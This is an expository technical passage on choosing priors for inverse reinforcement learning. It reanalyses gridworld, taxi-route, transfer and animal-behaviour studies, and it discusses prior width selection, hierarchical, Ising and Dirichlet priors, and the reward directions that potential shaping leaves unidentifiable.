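Choi and Kim used boards of 24 × 24 and 32 × 32 squares, on which an agent's move fails 30% of the time and sends it in a random direction. They divided each board into square regions with one reward weight each, and drew the weights from a zero-mean Gaussian, keeping them between −1 and 1. Each data set held ten paths of 50 steps by an optimal agent. They then computed MAP estimates with the softmax likelihood and two priors, a uniform one and the Gaussian behind the true weights. The weight error is the L2 distance from the true weights, and the value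 loss is what an agent loses by following the best policy for the estimate:

| Board and number of weights | Weight error, uniform | Weight error, Gaussian | Value loss, uniform | Value loss, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 × 24, 36 | 4.45 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 24 × 24, 144 | 8.46 | 1.30 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| 24 × 24, 576 | 13.87 | 2.40 | 1.06 | 0.40 |
| 32 × 32, 64 | 5.68 | 0.94 | 1.63 | 0.41 |
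| 32 × 32, 256 | 10.50 | 1.62 | 1.34 | 0.77 |
| 32 × 32, 1,024 | 18.21 | 3.17 | 2.17 | 0.87 |

Guessing zero for every weight, without any data, might have done as well as using the Gaussian prior, even though the weight errors seem to favour that prior strongly. For d weights, this guess gives an error of about σ√d, where σ is the prior's standard deviation. Choi and Kim don't report this baseline, and its size depends on whether 0.1 is the prior's variance, as printed, or its standard deviation. If it is the variance, σ is about 0.32 and the baseline is 1.9, 3.8 and 7.6 for 36, 144 and 576 weights, so the estimates are far better than guessing zero. If it is the standard deviation, the baseline is 0.6, 1.2 and 2.4, and the estimates are no better than guessing zero.

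The amount of data supports the second reading. A data set has 500 actions, each in one of four directions, so it carries at most 1,000 bits of information about the reward. With 1,024 weights and a variance of 0.1, the Gaussian prior's estimate would have cut the error from 10.1 to 3.17, which takes about 1,700 bits by a standard bound from information theory. So the small weight errors probably mean only that the estimates stayed near zero, where the true weights also were. Under the uniform prior the weights could grow, and larger weights usually fit better when an agent makes no mistakes.

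The value losses are better evidence, since a zero reward gives no reason to prefer one policy over another. With 36 weights on the smaller board, the prior made little difference. With 576 weights, more than the number of observed steps, the Gaussian prior cut the loss by more than half, probably because it kept the weights of rarely visited squares from drifting. These are averages over only ten data sets, and no real observer knows the true prior. *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2015), by the same researchers, drops the distance between rewards as a measure because nearby rewards can lead to different policies and distant ones to the same policy.

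### Setting the width by held-out behaviour

The most common way to set the strength of a penalty is to test how well each setting predicts behaviour that the fit didn't use:

1. Divide the demonstrations into groups of whole paths.
2. For each candidate width, compute the MAP estimate from all groups but one, and then the log-likelihood of the group left out.
3. Repeat until each group has been left out once, and add up the log-likelihoods.
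4. Choose the width with the highest total and refit with all the data.

Held-out data should consist of whole paths, because the steps along one path have a lot in common, such as a destination. An observer who wants to predict new individuals should hold out whole individuals. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, for instance, holds out all the data from one mouse.

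In the ten-choice example, one can leave out a single choice at a time. If the agent picked option 1 eight times, the fit sees 7 of 9 when the missing choice is option 1, and 8 of 9 when it is option 2. Under a Laplace prior with a moderate penalty, the total is

8 log((7 − 1/b)/9) + 2 log((1 + 1/b)/9),

which is highest at 1/b = 0.6, or b = 1.67. Refitting to all ten choices gives w = 1.05, compared with 1.39 for maximum likelihood. If the agent picked option 1 all ten times, the total is 10 log((9 − 1/b)/9), which is highest with no penalty at all. The estimate is then infinite, so the method removes the prior exactly where the prior was needed most.

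The choice of score matters too. Choi and Kim's later paper also counts how often the inferred policy picks a different action from an optimal agent on held-out paths. This miss rate was less stable than the value loss, because a nearly harmless mistake counts as much as a disastrous one. Computing the value loss, however, requires the true reward and a reliable model of the environment.

### Setting the width by marginal likelihood

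The marginal likelihood uses all the data at once. It is the probability of the behaviour averaged over the prior,

P(D | σ) = ∫ P(D | r) P(r | σ) dr,

and the observer chooses the σ that makes it largest. A very narrow prior scores poorly if the behaviour calls for large rewards. A very wide one scores poorly because most of the rewards it allows would have produced different behaviour. For 8 of 10 choices, the maximum is at σ of about 1.3, which gives w = 1.04. At σ = 10, the marginal likelihood is only a quarter as high.

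Choosing the prior width σ by maximizing the marginal likelihood works better when many reward entries share one σ, because their spread then carries information about it. Ten choices and one unknown reward provide little information about σ. If all ten choices favour the same option, the marginal likelihood keeps rising towards ½ as σ grows, so maximizing it amounts to using no prior.

The integral is hard to compute in IRL because evaluating each reward requires solving a separate planning problem. One shortcut is to approximate the posterior with a Gaussian centered on the MAP estimate, as *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) does, and integrate the Gaussian instead. This fails for a Laplace prior when some entries of the estimate are exactly zero, because the posterior isn't differentiable there. The paper treats the prior variance as a hyperparameter to tune. As the variance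 approaches zero, the estimate approaches the prior mean regardless of what the expert does.

### A prior on the width

Choi and Kim's hierarchical model replaces the fixed width with a second prior. Each reward entry has its own Gaussian prior, whose mean and precision are unknown and follow a normal-gamma distribution. Averaging over them, with the constants that Choi and Kim chose, gives each entry a density proportional to

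(1 + r²/4)^(−3/2).

This is a Student t-distribution with two degrees of freedom, and its penalty is (3/2) log(1 + r²/4). The pull towards zero grows until r = 2 and then weakens, so the prior restrains large rewards less than a Gaussian does. Since it fades to nothing at zero, it produces no exact zeros. Unlike the other two methods, it gives a finite estimate for a perfectly consistent agent:

| Method | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
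|---|---|---|
| Laplace, width from held-out choices | 1.05 | infinite |
| Gaussian, width from marginal likelihood | 1.04 | infinite |
| Choi and Kim's hierarchical prior | 1.04 | 2.54 |

Choi and Kim want their model to learn the prior from behaviour, but it can learn little about it because every entry has a separate mean and precision. Learning about one entry therefore doesn't change the prior on another, and the result is a fixed prior with heavy tails. The model could learn a width from behaviour only if the entries shared one.

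The hierarchical model also estimates the agent's consistency, which has an exponential prior. In gridworlds where 30% of the regions had rewards from a standard normal distribution, the model lost much less value than a MAP estimate with a standard normal prior and a consistency of 1. Its estimate of the consistency was much higher than 1, as expected for an agent that made no mistakes. Raising the consistency has the same effect on predicted behaviour as widening the prior, so this comparison can't separate their effects. Maximum entropy IRL, which Choi and Kim classify as having a uniform prior, did about as well as the hierarchical model here, but did worse when the demonstrator chose at random among all actions within a certain distance of the best.

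They also tested the model on 1,861 trips by 20 San Francisco taxis, on a network of 20,518 road segments. With a quarter of the data held out at a time, the hierarchical model predicted turns and routes best, followed by the simpler MAP estimate. Maximum entropy IRL did worse than a simple rule that set rewards by how often drivers used each kind of road. This test is harder than predicting more of the same trips because each trip had its own destination, but the roads did not change.

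### What held-out behaviour cannot test

An observer can use held-out behaviour to check whether a prior is too strong or too weak, but only for the parts of the reward that affect behaviour. Potential shaping doesn't change the demonstrator's actions in its own environment, so it doesn't change the held-out likelihood. The marginal likelihood has the same limitation, because two priors that match on the identifiable part of the reward and differ only in the shaping directions give any behaviour the same probability. An observer who picks σ by either method and applies it to every direction assumes that the unidentifiable part of the reward varies as much as the identifiable part.

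To test that assumption, the observer has to change the world. The observer fits a reward under each prior in the original world, computes the policy each reward predicts in the new one, and compares these predictions with what the agent does there. For example, when moving fails in state A of the two-state world, the Laplace estimate of the staying reward predicts that the agent chooses "stay" there 50% of the time, and the Gaussian estimate predicts 48%. If the Laplace estimate is right, the odds in its favour take about 2,400 observations, on average, to reach 20 to 1. That is a poor test, but the observer can compute the predictions beforehand and look for a world where they differ more.

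Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, develop a way to choose such worlds. They calculate how strongly the agent's policy in each available world depends on each direction of the reward, then request the next demonstration in the world where it would add most to what earlier demonstrations revealed. In one test, the agent had to reach goals in mazes, and the method often chose mazes that were impossible to solve. An agent that cannot reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach have the same reward.

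They also tested rewards in 1,000 worlds that the learner had never seen. Each learner had 100 demonstrations from random worlds with 20 states and 5 actions, and the scores are 100 times the largest loss in any of the new worlds:

| What the learner used | Ten worlds, all very different | Ten worlds, some alike |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred reward, one world | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copied policy, one world | 15.05 | 20.01 |
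| Inferred reward, ten worlds in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Inferred reward, worlds chosen by the method | 2.86 | 12.63 |

A reward inferred in one world did worse than copying the agent. Held-out paths from that world would not have revealed the problem, because the missing information concerns weight directions that have no effect there. Villin and colleagues prove a two-part bound on the loss in a new world. The first part is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors. The second is of order gB², where g measures how much the new world depends on directions that none of the available worlds reveals, and B is the assumed limit on the length of the weight vector. More demonstrations in the same worlds do not reduce the second part. Their experiments compare worlds, not priors, but a comparison of priors would also need to test the inferred rewards in new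 worlds.

### No prior is neutral

A uniform prior within some bounds can favour some policies over others, even if the observer chose it because they had no view about the reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) prove this in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*. In the two-state world, for example, if all four state-action rewards are uniform between −1 and 1, staying put in both states is optimal with probability 14%, while each of the other three policies is optimal with probability 29%. Under independent Gaussian priors with mean zero and equal variances, staying put is optimal with probability 13%, whatever the variance.

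Lazzati and Metelli construct priors that treat all policies equally by bounding the values and advantages that a reward leads to, instead of the reward itself. (An advantage is the difference between an action's value and the value of its state.) Such a prior depends on the environment, and it may favour some policies again once the environment changes. Under such a prior, the average of the rewards that fit a softmax agent with soft Q-values is log π, up to scale and a constant, where π is the agent's policy. In their simulations, where the new environment reversed the effect of every direction key, the resulting policies tended to repeat the demonstrated key presses.

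Centring the prior on zero is no more neutral. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that it is generally safer than assuming that unreachable states contain incentives, but this depends on the other rewards. Suppose an agent moves from A to B, and the observer assigns an unknown state C a reward of 0. C is less attractive than B if the observer explains the move by a reward of 1 in B, but as attractive as B if the observer explains it by a reward of −1 in A and leaves B at 0.

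### Ising and Dirichlet priors

Knowledge about the task is a better source for a prior than neutrality. Ramachandran and Amir tried this with adventure games, in which an agent explores a dungeon for treasure and avoids guards and traps. Yes-or-no features describe each state, such as whether the agent has a key or a door is locked. Two states that differ in only one feature probably have similar rewards. Once the agent has picked up the treasure, for example, the lock on the door no longer matters. Ramachandran and Amir expressed this with a prior from physics, the Ising model:

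P(r) ∝ exp(−J Σ r(s)r(s′) − H Σ r(s)),

where the first sum runs over neighbouring pairs of states. They generated games from a database of common-sense knowledge, and the Ising prior recovered the rewards significantly better than independent uniform or Gaussian priors.

The formula favours neighbours with opposite rewards when J is positive, so J has to be negative here. The Ising model was designed for variables that are either −1 or 1, and its density grows without limit when rewards can be any number. Adding a squared penalty rᵢ²/(2σ²) for each state fixes this as long as 1/σ² exceeds |J| times the number of neighbours. The result is a Gaussian prior with correlated rewards, so a weighted L2 penalty gives an observer the same benefit.

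Tossou and Dimitrakakis tried a Dirichlet prior in *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments*, but it did not improve on a uniform one. A Dirichlet prior fixes the sum of the reward weights, which separates the reward from the agent's consistency. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* counts this separation as an advantage. With the Dirichlet prior, however, Tossou and Dimitrakakis had to restart a local search from random points, whereas the uniform prior gave a concave problem that standard software solves quickly. They suggest that this difference may explain the result.

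The problem is probably the prior itself. The version written out in full puts the prior on the weights of the value function and sets every Dirichlet parameter to ½. Its density is therefore infinite wherever a weight is zero, as with the horseshoe prior, and a more thorough search would only end closer to zero. The experiment is weak evidence against Dirichlet priors and mostly shows that this one doesn't suit MAP estimation.

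### When the prior is wrong

*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) tests the effect of assuming a wrong Gaussian prior variance. The demonstrator repeatedly chooses among four options while still learning which is best, and the observer assumes the wrong prior variance for one of them. Over 2,000 rounds, the errors were largest at the beginning and generally fell as observations accumulated. They were worst when the wrong variance was for the best option. This setting is close to ideal for correcting a wrong prior with data, because choices don't affect later states and potential shaping can't make an error undetectable. In a sequential problem, more data never corrects an error along the shaping directions.

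An observer can also compare a prior with the results of earlier tasks. *Priors Matter* (2025) did this for ordinary reinforcement learning by training Q-networks on 18 tasks and pooling the weights of their second layers. The pooled weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian, which the paper presents as evidence that the usual Gaussian prior is wrong. But pooling can produce heavy tails by itself. If the weights in each task were Gaussian, with a width that varied between tasks, the pooled weights would still have heavier tails than a Gaussian. The remedy would then be to keep the Gaussian prior and set its width separately for each task.

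Researchers who study animals can't observe the true reward, so they mostly judge their models by how well they predict behavior. Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, inferred changing rewards for mice hunting crickets or learning a labyrinth, and their models predicted held-out actions. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) used the test-set log-likelihood to decide how many past steps the model of a mouse should include. A score that was used to choose a model slightly overstates how good that model is, so a final test needs data that weren't used to choose it.

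The strength of the prior doesn't always matter for prediction. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) varied the strength of a Gaussian prior that makes a mouse's mix of behaviours, rather than its rewards, change smoothly over time, and found that performance hardly depended on it. *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* puts a squared penalty on differences in value between neighbouring states, then calculates the reward from the smoothed values. The penalty acts as a Gaussian prior on how good states are in the long run, which can be smooth even when the rewards are not.

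Brain recordings can provide a check on inferred rewards that doesn't depend on behaviour. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared inferred rewards for rodents with measured dopamine levels. It treats the reward as varying from moment to moment, and a skewed distribution for this variation matched the recordings better than a symmetric Gaussian. This distribution describes the reward itself rather than the observer's uncertainty about it, so it isn't a prior in the usual sense, but its shape must be chosen just as a prior's must.

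Even this check may not identify the reward along the shaping directions. According to a leading theory, dopamine signals the error in an animal's prediction of reward, r + γV(s′) − V(s), where V is the value the animal expects from a state. This error equals the reward r after potential shaping with Φ = V. If the theory is right, an inferred reward could match the recordings closely and still be a shaped version of the reward the animal is pursuing.
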